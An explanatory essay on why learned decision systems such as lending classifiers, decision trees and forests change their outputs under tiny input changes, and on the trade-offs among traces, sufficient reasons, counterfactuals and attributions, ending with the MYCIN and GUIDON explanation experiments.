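# Why small input changes can produce very different outputs in learned decision systems, and what that means for explaining them

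## How a learned classifier decides, and what counts as explaining a decision

A learned decision system is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a rule fitted to data rather than written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They include decision trees, forests of many trees, neural networks and the language models behind chatbots. These systems are hard to explain partly because inputs that a person would call the same can receive very different outputs. In addition, all but the smallest systems contain so many possible routes from input to output that a person would learn nothing from a list of them. The two difficulties are connected, because an explanation that fits one input may be false for a very similar one.

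### Scores, labels and the boundary between them

The simplest case is a classifier, a system that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The input is a list of features, which are measured properties such as an income or the brightness of a pixel. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) describes a common design in which the classifier computes a numerical score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score.

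Take an invented lender that looks at two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros. Suppose that fitting to past loans has produced these formulas:

- score for "grant" = income − 20
- score for "refuse" = 2 × debt

If the two scores tie, the applicant gets the loan. Ana earns 40 and owes 9, so "grant" beats "refuse" by 20 to 18. Ben earns 40 and owes 11, so "refuse" beats "grant" by 22 to 20. If we plot applicants as points, with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis, the points where the scores tie form a straight line. It starts at an income of 20 with no debt and rises by 1 for every 2 of extra income. Applicants on or below the line get the loan, and those above it do not. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output switches from one label to another. A neural network's boundary bends, and with thousands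 of features nobody can draw it, but it still separates inputs that get different labels.

### Why some jumps are unavoidable

Ana and Ben get different labels, so the label must switch abruptly somewhere between them. An applicant halfway between them gets a label that differs from either Ana's or Ben's. We can take the half of the interval whose ends have different labels and keep halving in the same way. After eighteen rounds, the applicants at the two ends have debts less than a cent apart, but only one of them gets the loan.

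This argument does not depend on the lender's formulas. Zhou and colleagues prove that a classifier whose inputs vary continuously over a bounded region is continuous only if it gives every input the same label. If a continuous classifier used two or more labels, the inputs under each label would form an open set, a region that includes all the points close enough to any point in it. These regions would fill the whole input space without overlapping, and a space that is all in one piece cannot be divided that way. Adding a label such as "refer to a clerk" only moves the jumps to the edges of the referral band, since the theorem holds for any number of labels. Real debts come in whole cents, so the halving eventually stops at two neighbouring amounts with different labels.

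A jump is therefore not a sign of a defect. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, add that this instability does no harm as long as a randomly chosen input is unlikely to fall near the boundary. Whether it does harm depends on how close the boundary is to the inputs the system actually receives.

### How close is close

A perturbation is a change made to an input, and its size depends on how it is measured. One common measure is the largest change to any single feature. Another is the Euclidean length, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ana's lead is 2 points. She loses the loan if her debt alone rises by just over 1,000 euros, or if her income alone falls by just over 2,000. If her debt rises and her income falls together, 667 euros each is enough. The shortest straight-line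 distance from her point to the boundary is 894 euros. These figures all describe the same gap, and Zhou and colleagues note that choosing an adequate measure remains an open problem.

Sensitivity is the change in the output divided by the change in the input. Ana's lead shrinks by 2 for each unit of added debt, and by 3 when both features move one unit against her. The largest such ratio near an input is the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the lead by this constant gives a radius within which the label cannot change, here 2/3, or the same 667 euros. For the networks described below, computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. The ratio makes sense only for scores, because for labels it is zero almost everywhere and grows without limit as two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary get closer together.

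Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, show this for a classifier that computes a weighted sum. If every feature may change by a small amount, the score can move by that amount times the number of features times the average size of the weights. With weights of average size 1, a change of 0.01 per feature can move a two-feature score by 0.02 and a 100,000-feature score by 1,000. They also consider points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in a space of many dimensions, with the equator as the boundary between classes. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of the points are less than 0.1 above or below the equator, so almost every input is close to the boundary, even for a perfect classifier. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*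 (2021) reaches a similar result for the space of all possible images.

Almost all possible images look like static, and nobody submits them to a classifier. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart real images are. They searched CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for the closest pair of training images with different labels. The largest difference at any pixel was 0.212, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The perturbations usually tested on CIFAR-10 change each pixel by at most 0.031. Yang and colleagues also prove that whenever classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class labels every input correctly and keeps that label under every perturbation up to half the gap.

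The proof assumes that the full extent of each class is known, but no training set supplies that information, and the training methods tested fell well short of the ideal. Still, the paper's evidence is more relevant to ordinary inputs. Image classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that the system gets them wrong. In collections like these, the pictures do not force the boundary to run so close to them, and much of the problem therefore comes from how training places it.

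### Sensitivity, randomness and error

When a system answers a slightly different question differently, the change in the question may not be the cause, because the system might also have answered the original question differently if asked again. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually draw each token at random from a list of weighted candidates. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run repeats exactly if the generator's state, the model, its input and the numerical environment all stay fixed. Users seldom control all of these. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave different outputs to exact repeats about a quarter of the time even at temperature zero, the setting meant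 to remove the random draw. Anyone testing sensitivity therefore has to repeat the unchanged input first to see how much the answer varies.

Rounding inside the computer also varies between machines. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept a language model, its records and its decision threshold fixed and changed only the arithmetic. The tasks included mortgage lending and hospital readmission. A decision can flip only if its score is within the rounding error of the threshold. With coarser rounding, 41 of 204,204 decisions changed on one graphics processor and 39 on another, and the people affected were not all the same.

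Chance also affects training. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes 100 forests trained with different random seeds to predict rearrest. All 100 agreed about one person but split roughly evenly over another, and about 20% of predictions in the data set were split this way. The effect can be smaller. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a risk-assessment system in use for over 15 years and found that similarly accurate models agreed far more often than they would in the theoretical worst case.

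Sensitivity to small changes is different from error. A lender that refuses everybody has no sensitivity but is often wrong. Conversely, if the law forbids loans to anyone who owes more than 10,000 euros, a correct system must change its answer at 10,000 euros and one cent. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish a changed prediction from a wrong one, and show that the two coincide when the original prediction was right and the small change does not alter the right answer. The second condition plainly holds for two photographs that look identical, but it may not hold for two loan applicants who differ only slightly.

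### Paths

In a decision tree, a path is the sequence of tests that leads an input to a label. For example, one path might check whether income is at least 30 (yes), then whether debt is under 10 (no), and end at the label "refuse". Each input follows exactly one path. A tree with up to 20 yes-or-no tests in a row can have 1,048,576 different paths.

Many neural networks have something close to a tree's path, though they contain no questions. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function max(0, x), known as ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. For any given input, some units are active and the rest are not, and this pattern is the path. Suppose the lender's "refuse" score were 4 × max(0, debt − 5), with debt in thousands of euros. At a debt of 4, the unit is inactive, and another 100 euros of debt changes nothing. At a debt of 6, it is active,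 and each further thousand adds 4 points. As long as the pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the features. When a unit switches, the slope of the score changes abruptly, but the score itself doesn't jump as it does in a tree. A network of 300 such units allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a 91-digit number, though many of them can never occur. Enumeration, which means going through every path one by one, is infeasible at that size unless most paths can be ruled out first.

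Researchers who study language models also use "path" to mean a chain of influences between features, the units of meaning they find inside the network.

### Four kinds of explanation

Ben wants to know why the lender turned him down.

A full trace gives him the whole calculation: 40 − 20 = 20, 2 × 11 = 22, and 22 is more than 20.

A sufficient reason is a smallest set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. For an applicant who earns 15, income alone is a sufficient reason, since the lender refuses that income even with no debt. Ben would get the loan with a higher income alone or a lower debt alone, so his only sufficient reason is his entire application. Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation, and compute it using formal logic.

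A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. For example, Ben would have got the loan if his debt had been 10 instead of 11, or if his income had been 42. Both explanations are true, so someone has to choose which one to give him.

An attribution gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. Ben's balance of "grant" over "refuse" is 22 points lower than that of an applicant who earns 50 and owes 5, with 10 points due to income and 12 to debt. If he is instead compared with someone who earns 40 and owes 5, the whole difference is due to debt. The attribution thus depends on which applicant Ben is compared with, and the lender's formulas do not specify that.

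### What an explanation has to do

We can test any explanation by asking whether it is true of the system, whether it still holds for nearby inputs, and whether a person can use it to predict, check or contest a decision.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) describes systems in which one model makes a decision and a second, trained on explanations that people gave in the past, writes the explanation. These explanations may be plausible but have little to do with the decision. He also warns that saliency maps, attributions that highlight the parts of an image with the most influence on the output, may look very different after a single pixel is moved.

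On the third test, the full trace does best when the system is what Lipton calls simulatable, meaning that a person can take the input and the system's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Ben can do this with two formulas. For decision trees, Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole tree from the length of one path through it. A person can easily follow a path of twenty tests in a tree with a million paths, but will then know little about what the tree does with other people. Lipton concludes that trees and rule lists are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

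Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a trace is an explanation at all. He argues that displaying a causal chain only attributes causes, and that a lay reader may not understand it. He reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other, and argues that explanations are contrastive and selective. People ask why one thing happened and not another, even when they don't state the alternative. They also rarely want the complete cause of an event, and pick one or two causes out of many. His example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why the program labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stinger.

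*Semantics and explanation* (2020) observes that the counterfactual does best by this standard, because it names a contrast and leaves out nearly everything else. Not everyone accepts the standard for every question. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no hidden contrast and must be answered with an unbroken causal chain. An engineer looking for a fault in the lender's program may well be asking that kind of question.

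Selecting what to include in an explanation also has a drawback. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be the better one to give, if the aim is to win a person's trust. That may suit the lender, but not Ben, who wants to know whether the refusal was right. Lipton argues that a decision is contestable only if its explanation consists of claims that somebody could show to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision once somebody has.

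## Decision trees and forests: when the path is not the reason

A decision tree seems the easiest learned decision system to explain, because every decision comes with the short list of tests that led to it. Suppose the lender from the previous section replaces its two formulas with a tree. The first test is whether the applicant's yearly income is at least 30,000 euros. Applicants who pass get the loan if they owe less than 10,000 euros. Applicants who fail get the loan if they have held the same job for at least five years.

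Carla earns exactly 30,000 euros, owes 12,000 and has been in her job for six years. Her income takes her to the debt test, which she fails, so the lender refuses her. If she earned one euro less, she would go to the job test and get the loan. That euro changes both the decision and which features matter. Carla was refused because of her debt, but debt has no effect on the decision for an applicant who earns 29,999 euros.

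The scores from the lender's old formulas had no such jumps. One more euro of debt raised the "refuse" score by 0.002 points, which changed the label only if the two scores were almost tied. A test in a tree has two results, so missing a threshold by one euro has the same effect as missing it by 20,000. The tests divide a plot of two features into rectangles, and the output is constant within each rectangle and can jump only at the edges.

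### The path and the reason

Carla's path explains her refusal well. It has two tests, and everyone with the same two results is refused, whatever their job record. Some paths don't work like this, although researchers have long assumed that paths in general do. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent a standard method for fitting trees: "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". They then give a small counterexample.

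Their rule has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 whenever (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) holds. We can read it as a lending rule in which x1 is a steady job, x2 is savings, x3 is a guarantor and x4 is a house. An applicant gets the loan with a steady job and savings, or with a guarantor and a house. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) represents an applicant with a steady job, no savings, a guarantor and a house.

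When Izza and colleagues fitted a tree to this rule, the applicant's path ran through all four features: a steady job, no savings, a guarantor and a house. But with the guarantor and the house, she gets the loan whether or not she has a job or savings. Reading the path as an explanation would also make her lack of savings a reason for the loan. Removing any of the tree's tests would make it wrong for some applicants, so the tree is not badly built.

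The guarantor and the house form a sufficient reason because together they fix the output and neither does so alone. Removing any feature from a sufficient reason would leave the output unfixed, but another sufficient reason for the same decision may be shorter. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids. The tree uses four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot starts from the base of an older one. For a plant with all four, the path lists all four, but fragrance and sympodial growth are a sufficient reason. Another is the combination of the leaves, the large flowers and sympodial growth.

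### Dropping the tests that do not matter

To find a sufficient reason, Izza and colleagues start with the features on the path and test them one at a time. They let the feature take any value and search the tree for a path to a different label that is consistent with the values of the remaining features. They keep the feature if such a path exists and drop it permanently otherwise, then move on to the next.

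For the applicant with the guarantor, working from the end of her path back to the start, this goes as follows:

- House: without one, she would follow the path "steady job, no savings, guarantor, no house", which ends in a refusal. The house stays.
- Guarantor: without one, she would follow the path "steady job, no savings, no guarantor", which also ends in a refusal. The guarantor stays.
- Savings: with savings as well as a steady job, she would get the loan at once. Savings can go.
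- Steady job: without one, she would go straight to the tests for a guarantor and a house, and pass both. The job can go too.

Each check needs at most one pass through the tree, so the procedure is fast. Training a tree with one of the programs that Izza and colleagues used averaged 70 seconds, while removing the redundant tests from a whole tree averaged 0.06 seconds.

With numerical features, the wording of the reason also matters. "Income of exactly 30,000 euros and debt of exactly 12,000" is a sufficient reason for Carla's refusal, but it applies to hardly anyone else. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, therefore keep the conditions as they appear on the path, which for Carla are income of at least 30,000 and debt of at least 10,000. This reason applies to everyone on her path. It also shows her how close her income is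 to a threshold, though she would have to look at the other branch to learn that a lower income would have got her the loan.

Better training cannot prevent redundant tests altogether. Izza and colleagues (2022) prove this with a rule that outputs 1 if at least one of m features is 1. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with at least one of m kinds of default on record. At each test in the tree, a "yes" leads to a refusal, and a "no" leaves the same problem with one fewer kind of default. Any tree that classifies every applicant correctly must therefore contain a path with m − 1 answers of "no" followed by a single "yes". With m = 20, the explanation for an applicant on that path has twenty entries. Nineteen are for defaults she never committed, and the other is a sufficient reason for the refusal by itself.

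Izza and colleagues also show that a tree can avoid all redundancy only if its rule splits into cases that never overlap and from which nothing can be removed. They consider such rules very unlikely in practice.

### How common redundant paths are

Measurements by Izza and colleagues support this. For their 2020 paper, they trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs and counted a path as redundant if at least one of its features could be dropped. On average, 32% of paths were redundant with Interpretable AI, a commercial program that they limited to six tests in a row, and 47% with ITI, an academic program that built deeper trees. The share varied widely between datasets. On one set of loan data, about 70% of paths were redundant with either program, but on a letter-recognition task it was 1% with Interpretable AI and 6% with ITI.

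Small trees have redundant paths too. Some programs search for "optimal sparse" trees, which are meant to be as accurate as possible with few enough leaves for people to read. In four such trees from the literature, Izza and colleagues found that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant. One, fitted to data about criminal defendants, has only five paths, and three are redundant. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and found at least one redundant path in every tree. In a medical tree with 20 paths, 13 were redundant.

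Sufficient reasons are much shorter than paths mainly in deep trees. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, while its sufficient reasons had five or six features. Part of that gap probably exists because deep trees often test the same feature several times at different thresholds, whereas each feature is counted only once in a reason.

In the shallow trees, the procedure usually removed only a fifth to a third of the features on a redundant path, or one or two out of six. The extra features add little reading, but they keep a reader from telling which features mattered, and the reader may conclude that having no savings counted in an applicant's favour. The percentages are also of paths, not people, so we can't tell from them how many real applicants would receive a redundant explanation.

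The path accurately records the tests the program ran, but it fails as a reason because it mixes the conditions that guaranteed the result with others the program happened to test along the way.

### One decision, trillions of reasons

Replacing the path with a sufficient reason creates the opposite difficulty, because an input has only one path but can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons.

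Audemard and colleagues prove this with a tree in which every test concerns a different yes-or-no feature and every path has the same length. Take the version with 63 features, which is six tests deep and has 64 leaves. Suppose that in the bottom row "yes" always leads to a loan and "no" to a refusal, and consider an applicant with "yes" for all 63 features. We can count her sufficient reasons from the bottom of the tree upwards. A single bottom test has one reason, which is her answer to it. Now add a test above two branches that have the same number of reasons, a. One way to guarantee the loan is to fix her answer to the new test and add any reason from the branch she takes, which gives a possibilities. She can also leave the new test open and combine a reason from each branch, so that she gets the loan whichever way the test goes. This gives a × a possibilities. The total is a + a², and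 the count grows from level to level as follows:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

So a decision with a path of six tests has more than three million sufficient reasons. The shortest contain six features, and the longest contains 32.

For n features and a depth of log₂(n + 1), Audemard and colleagues give a simpler lower bound of (3/2) to the power (n + 1)/2, rounded down, on the number of sufficient reasons. With n = 63, the bound is 431,439. It holds only for some inputs, not for every input as they state, because the count relies on both branches below each test giving the applicant the same label. In the version with three features, an applicant has just one sufficient reason if the branch not taken would have ended in a refusal.

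Keeping only the shortest reasons does not always help. Audemard and colleagues construct another family of trees in which an input can have many shortest reasons. In one such tree, with 21 features and a depth of 11, one input has 1,024 shortest reasons, each with 11 features.

Real data produce similar numbers. Audemard and colleagues fitted trees of unlimited depth to 90 standard datasets and examined up to 100 test inputs per tree. On a set of loan data, the median decision had about 459 trillion sufficient reasons. One image of a handwritten digit had about 482 billion, some of which had few pixels in common. Other datasets had far fewer, with a median of 16 for data about criminal defendants. The large counts may also be partly due to the method's treatment of each numerical threshold as a separate yes-or-no feature. A reason then has to hold even for impossible applicants, such as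 one whose income is under 20,000 euros but not under 30,000.

In practice, decisions had far fewer shortest reasons than is theoretically possible. The median loan decision had three, and the median reason on that dataset contained 16 conditions.

### Why "why not?" is easier than "why?"

We can also ask what could have changed a decision, rather than what guaranteed it. Audemard and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can flip the label if their values change. The orchid has three: sympodial growth alone, fragrance together with the leaves, and fragrance together with flower size.

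A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set. Otherwise, all the features in some set could change and flip the label while the reason still held. For the orchid, a sufficient reason must therefore include sympodial growth and either fragrance, which belongs to both of the other sets, or the leaves and flower size together. These are the two reasons given earlier. Mathematicians call a collection that includes at least one member of every set a hitting set. The sufficient reasons are always the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, meaning those from which no feature can be removed without missing a set. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

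In a tree, each path to a different label gives at most one contrastive set, so a program can list them all quickly. But the number of ways to choose one feature from each set can multiply with every further set. On the loan data, the median decision had only 157 contrastive sets, most of them small, compared with its 459 trillion sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, find a similar imbalance for a broad class of classifiers that includes trees. Their algorithm lists all the shortest contrastive explanations, which they call necessary reasons, in time that grows moderately with the length of the list, while finding even one shortest sufficient reason is computationally hard. This gives counterfactual explanations a practical advantage when a lender has to explain a refusal to an applicant.

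### From one tree to a hundred

A forest combines the outputs of many trees and is often more accurate than a single tree. In a random forest, each tree votes for a label and the majority wins. In a boosted forest, each leaf holds a number, and the program adds the numbers from all the trees and chooses a label based on whether the sum is positive.

One euro of income can move an applicant to a different leaf in several trees at once, but the forest's decision changes only if the vote was already close. If 51 of 100 trees vote for a loan and approval needs more than half the votes, one tree switching reverses the decision. If 80 trees vote for it, at least 30 would have to switch. Voting therefore protects most applicants from small changes, but one euro can still change the decision for applicants whose vote is close.

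In a forest, an input no longer follows a single path. It reaches one leaf in each tree, so its route is a combination of leaves. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32¹⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, a number with 151 digits. Many of them can never occur, because one leaf may require an income above 30,000 euros and another an income below 25,000. We can estimate an upper limit on the rest. A tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests, so the forest has 3,100. If these are spread evenly over ten numerical features, each feature has at most 310 thresholds, which divide its range into at most 311 intervals. All inputs that share the same ten intervals reach the same leaves, so at most 311¹⁰ combinations can occur. This is about 8 × 10²⁴, far fewer than 32¹⁰⁰ but still too many to list.

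Even the trace of a single decision contains 500 tests in a forest of 100 trees where every leaf is five tests deep. Up to 49 of those trees may have voted against the outcome that the trace is supposed to explain.

Sufficient reasons still make sense for a forest, because the definition refers only to inputs and labels, but they are much harder to check. In a single tree, we can check separately whether the fixed values block each path to the other label. In a forest, we must check whether a single applicant with those values could reach unfavourable leaves in enough trees to change the label.

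*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) works out how much harder this makes various kinds of explanation. In the table below, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the system. "Hard" means no method is fast in every case, provided that the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP and related conjectures hold. Shapley values are attributions that average a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. The results for them assume that the features are statistically independent.

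| Task | One tree | Any number of trees | A fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given feature values fix the output | fast | hard | fast |
| Find the fewest features whose change can flip the output | fast | hard | fast |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | hard | harder still | hard |
| Compute how often the output stays the same if only some features are fixed | fast | hard | fast |
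| Compute Shapley values | fast | hard | fast |

The tasks marked "fast" in the last column are fast only when the forest has few trees, because the time grows roughly like the number of leaves per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give a billion combinations, which a computer can work through. A hundred trees with eight leaves each give a number with 91 digits. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones, and prove that explanation stays hard even if every tree in a large forest is tiny. A human reader would prefer the shallow trees, since a person can follow a tree with eight leaves but not one with 1,000. Their measure covers how fast a computer can produce an explanation, not whether a person can use it.

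### What current tools can list

"Hard" refers to the worst case, and real forests are often easier. In *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) tested two tools on 100 inputs from each of 20 datasets, with a limit of 100 seconds per input. The tools were PyXAI, which translates questions about trees into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, and their own program, which uses a logic-programming language better suited to producing lists. The forests had 100 trees, each at most six tests deep.

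For single trees, both tools listed all the sufficient reasons for every input. For forests, PyXAI found one sufficient reason for every input, and the new program found one for 58% of inputs. Both did worse at listing all the contrastive explanations for forests, with PyXAI succeeding for 43% of inputs and the new program for 6%. Listing all the sufficient reasons of a forest was not part of the comparison.

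Takemura and colleagues did try to list majority reasons, which are easier to check. A majority reason is a set of feature values that fixes the votes of more than half the trees, each considered separately. This guarantees the result, but it can include more conditions than necessary, because the result can be guaranteed even if which trees form the majority varies. The new program completed the list for 6% of inputs and PyXAI for 0.4%. On one dataset, the completed lists averaged about 133,000 majority reasons, with an average of 181 conditions in each, which is more than most people could use. These averages exclude inputs on which the program ran out of time, so the typical list may well be longer.

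Another approach is to convert the whole forest into a form that makes its reasons easy to extract. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, write the condition under which each tree votes for a label as a circuit of ANDs and ORs. They then connect these circuits through a sorting network, an arrangement of comparisons that puts its inputs in order. Sorting moves the votes in favour to the front, so the output in the middle position is true exactly when at least half the trees vote for the label. After a further conversion, a program can use the result to list all the sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for a decision. This takes more computing time than searching for a single reason, and tools that do only that search can handle forests with more trees.

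### Which reason to show

A defender of trees can reply that nobody needs the full list. For a single tree, a program can find one sufficient reason, usually a short one, in a fraction of a second. In the experiments by Audemard and colleagues, dropping one feature at a time often produced a reason of the shortest possible length, even though finding the shortest is hard in theory. This resolves the complaint about redundant paths but leaves open which reason an applicant should get.

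With the dropping procedure, the reason depends on the order in which the program tries to drop the features. If it starts with fragrance, the reason for the orchid's classification is its leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. If it starts with the leaves and then the large flowers, the reason is fragrance and sympodial growth. Both reasons are correct and neither includes an unnecessary feature, but readers who saw only one would form different ideas of what the tree's decisions depend on, according to which one they saw.

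One way to settle the choice is to prefer reasons made up of tests on the path, as Izza and colleagues (2022) do. They argue that a reason built from other features gives little insight into why inputs on that path get their label. Their preference ties the explanation to what the program did, but a path may still contain several reasons, such as the three found on one path through the thyroid tree.

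Another approach is to relax the guarantee. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), sufficient reasons are often criticized because they must hold for every possible input, which can make them too long to be informative. We could instead ask for values that give the same output for, say, 95% of the inputs that share them. But finding a reason of this kind from which nothing can be removed is hard even for a single tree. The dropping procedure works because fixing another value can never break a guarantee that already holds, but fixing another value can lower a percentage. Under the rule with the guarantor and the house, 7 of the 16 possible applicants (44%) get the loan. If we add a true fact about the applicant, her lack of savings, the share falls to 2 of 8 (25%).

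One formula can also combine all the reasons. Ji and Darwiche describe a tree that predicts who is susceptible to a disease. Susan is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight, and the tree classifies her as susceptible. Her age and blood type are a sufficient reason, and so are her age and weight. The formula "aged 55 or over, and either blood type A or overweight" covers both and is about as short as either of them. But the formula has one clause for each contrastive set, so the median decision in the loan data would need 157 clauses.

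Audemard and colleagues suggest summarising the reasons instead of listing them. Their program quickly finds the features that appear in every sufficient reason and those that appear in at least one. One image of a handwritten digit had about 19 million sufficient reasons, with 6 pixels appearing in all of them and 94 in at least one. With more computing time, the program also calculates the share of reasons that contain each pixel and can display these shares as a heat map.

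The features that appear in every reason also limit what an explanation can leave out. A lender that would rather not mention an applicant's age can give a sufficient reason without it, unless age appears in all of them. On the loan data, the median reason had 16 conditions, and the median number of conditions common to all reasons was 8. So for a typical applicant, whoever chooses the explanation decides about half of its conditions.

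## What people can do with a complete trace: the MYCIN medical program and later experiments

A lender who has to choose one reason among many could instead hand over the full trace of the decision. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. Doctors could get something close to a full trace by having MYCIN print the rules behind its questions and conclusions.

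Unlike a learned decision system, MYCIN ran on rules that researchers wrote by hand over several years of work with physicians, so the rules used medical terms and each had an author. When people had trouble with its explanations, fitting rules to data could not be the cause. Bad advice could not be the cause either. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) reports two formal evaluations in which MYCIN chose drugs about as well as the infectious disease faculty at Stanford's medical school.

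### Asking WHY and HOW

Each MYCIN rule linked a few conditions to a conclusion and gave the strength of the evidence as a number, with 1 for certainty. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give the example of a rule that concludes with a strength of 0.8 that an organism is Neisseria if it is round and its Gram stain is negative. The Gram stain is a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by how they take up a dye.

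MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal and turned their conditions into new goals, which it settled with further rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded every goal and every rule it tried. When a rule failed, it also recorded which condition was responsible.

Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule that needed the answer and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again moved up to the next goal, while HOW moved down to the evidence for something already established. In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor used the commands as follows:

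- The first WHY produced Rule 37. The program had already established that the organism was rod-shaped, had a negative Gram stain and could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught it outside hospital, the rule would conclude with a strength of 0.8 that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli.
- The second WHY produced Rule 3, which would use the family to identify the organism.
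- HOW, applied to the finding about oxygen, produced Rule 27 and the strength of its evidence.
- HOW, applied to the Gram stain, produced a reminder that the doctor had supplied that result in answer to question 11.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a survey in which 200 physicians rated explanations the most important requirement for a program like MYCIN. It also lists MYCIN's explanation errors, which included misreading what a user meant by a question. But the rules that WHY and HOW displayed were the ones the program was running, so the trace was accurate. It was not clear whether people could use the trace until someone tried to teach with it.

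### A rule without its reason

In the late 1970s William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. A student played the physician, asked for facts about a patient and proposed diagnoses, and GUIDON compared these with MYCIN's. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reports that the rules were unsuitable for teaching and that people other than their authors found them difficult to modify. Clancey had expected building GUIDON to be straightforward, because the rules came from experts and the explanation commands already existed. He based his conclusions on building the tutor and studying the rules, and did not compare students taught with and without the trace, so his work is better evidence of what the explanations lacked than of how much students' learning suffered.

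His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight years old (seven in some of his accounts). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that when he joined the project he understood the words in the rule but not why it was correct. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this information. Its WHY command could explain only how a piece of information would be useful to the program, so a doctor who asked why it needed the patient's age could learn only that the tetracycline rule used it.

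Someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. Clancey (1986) points out in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that tetracycline may be the only drug available for a child whose life is at risk, and saving the child then matters more than avoiding discoloured teeth. A student who has learned only the age limit cannot make that judgement. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) describe a similar gap in a rule for combining two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule leaves out the fact that the drugs reinforce each other against a dangerous bacterium, which a novice may need to know to understand the choice.

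The people who wrote the rules had little cause to include such reasons. Tetracycline affects the teeth of every young child in the same way, so the program would gain nothing by working through the chemistry for each patient. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey adds that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. A fuller trace would not have revealed the reasons, because they were not in the program.

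Adding them raises the problem of where to stop. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies readers when it connects to something they already know. If so, the right amount of detail depends on the reader, but MYCIN printed the same rule for everyone. Clancey also notes that a false explanation can be helpful. Teachers used to tell medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited the story, but it still works as a memory aid.

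Clancey could recover many of the reasons behind MYCIN's rules by spending hours with the people who wrote them, but the lender's tree has no author to ask. Its income threshold of 30,000 euros is there because it separated good loans from bad ones in past data, and the tree alone doesn't show whether it reflects a real pattern among borrowers or an accident of the sample.

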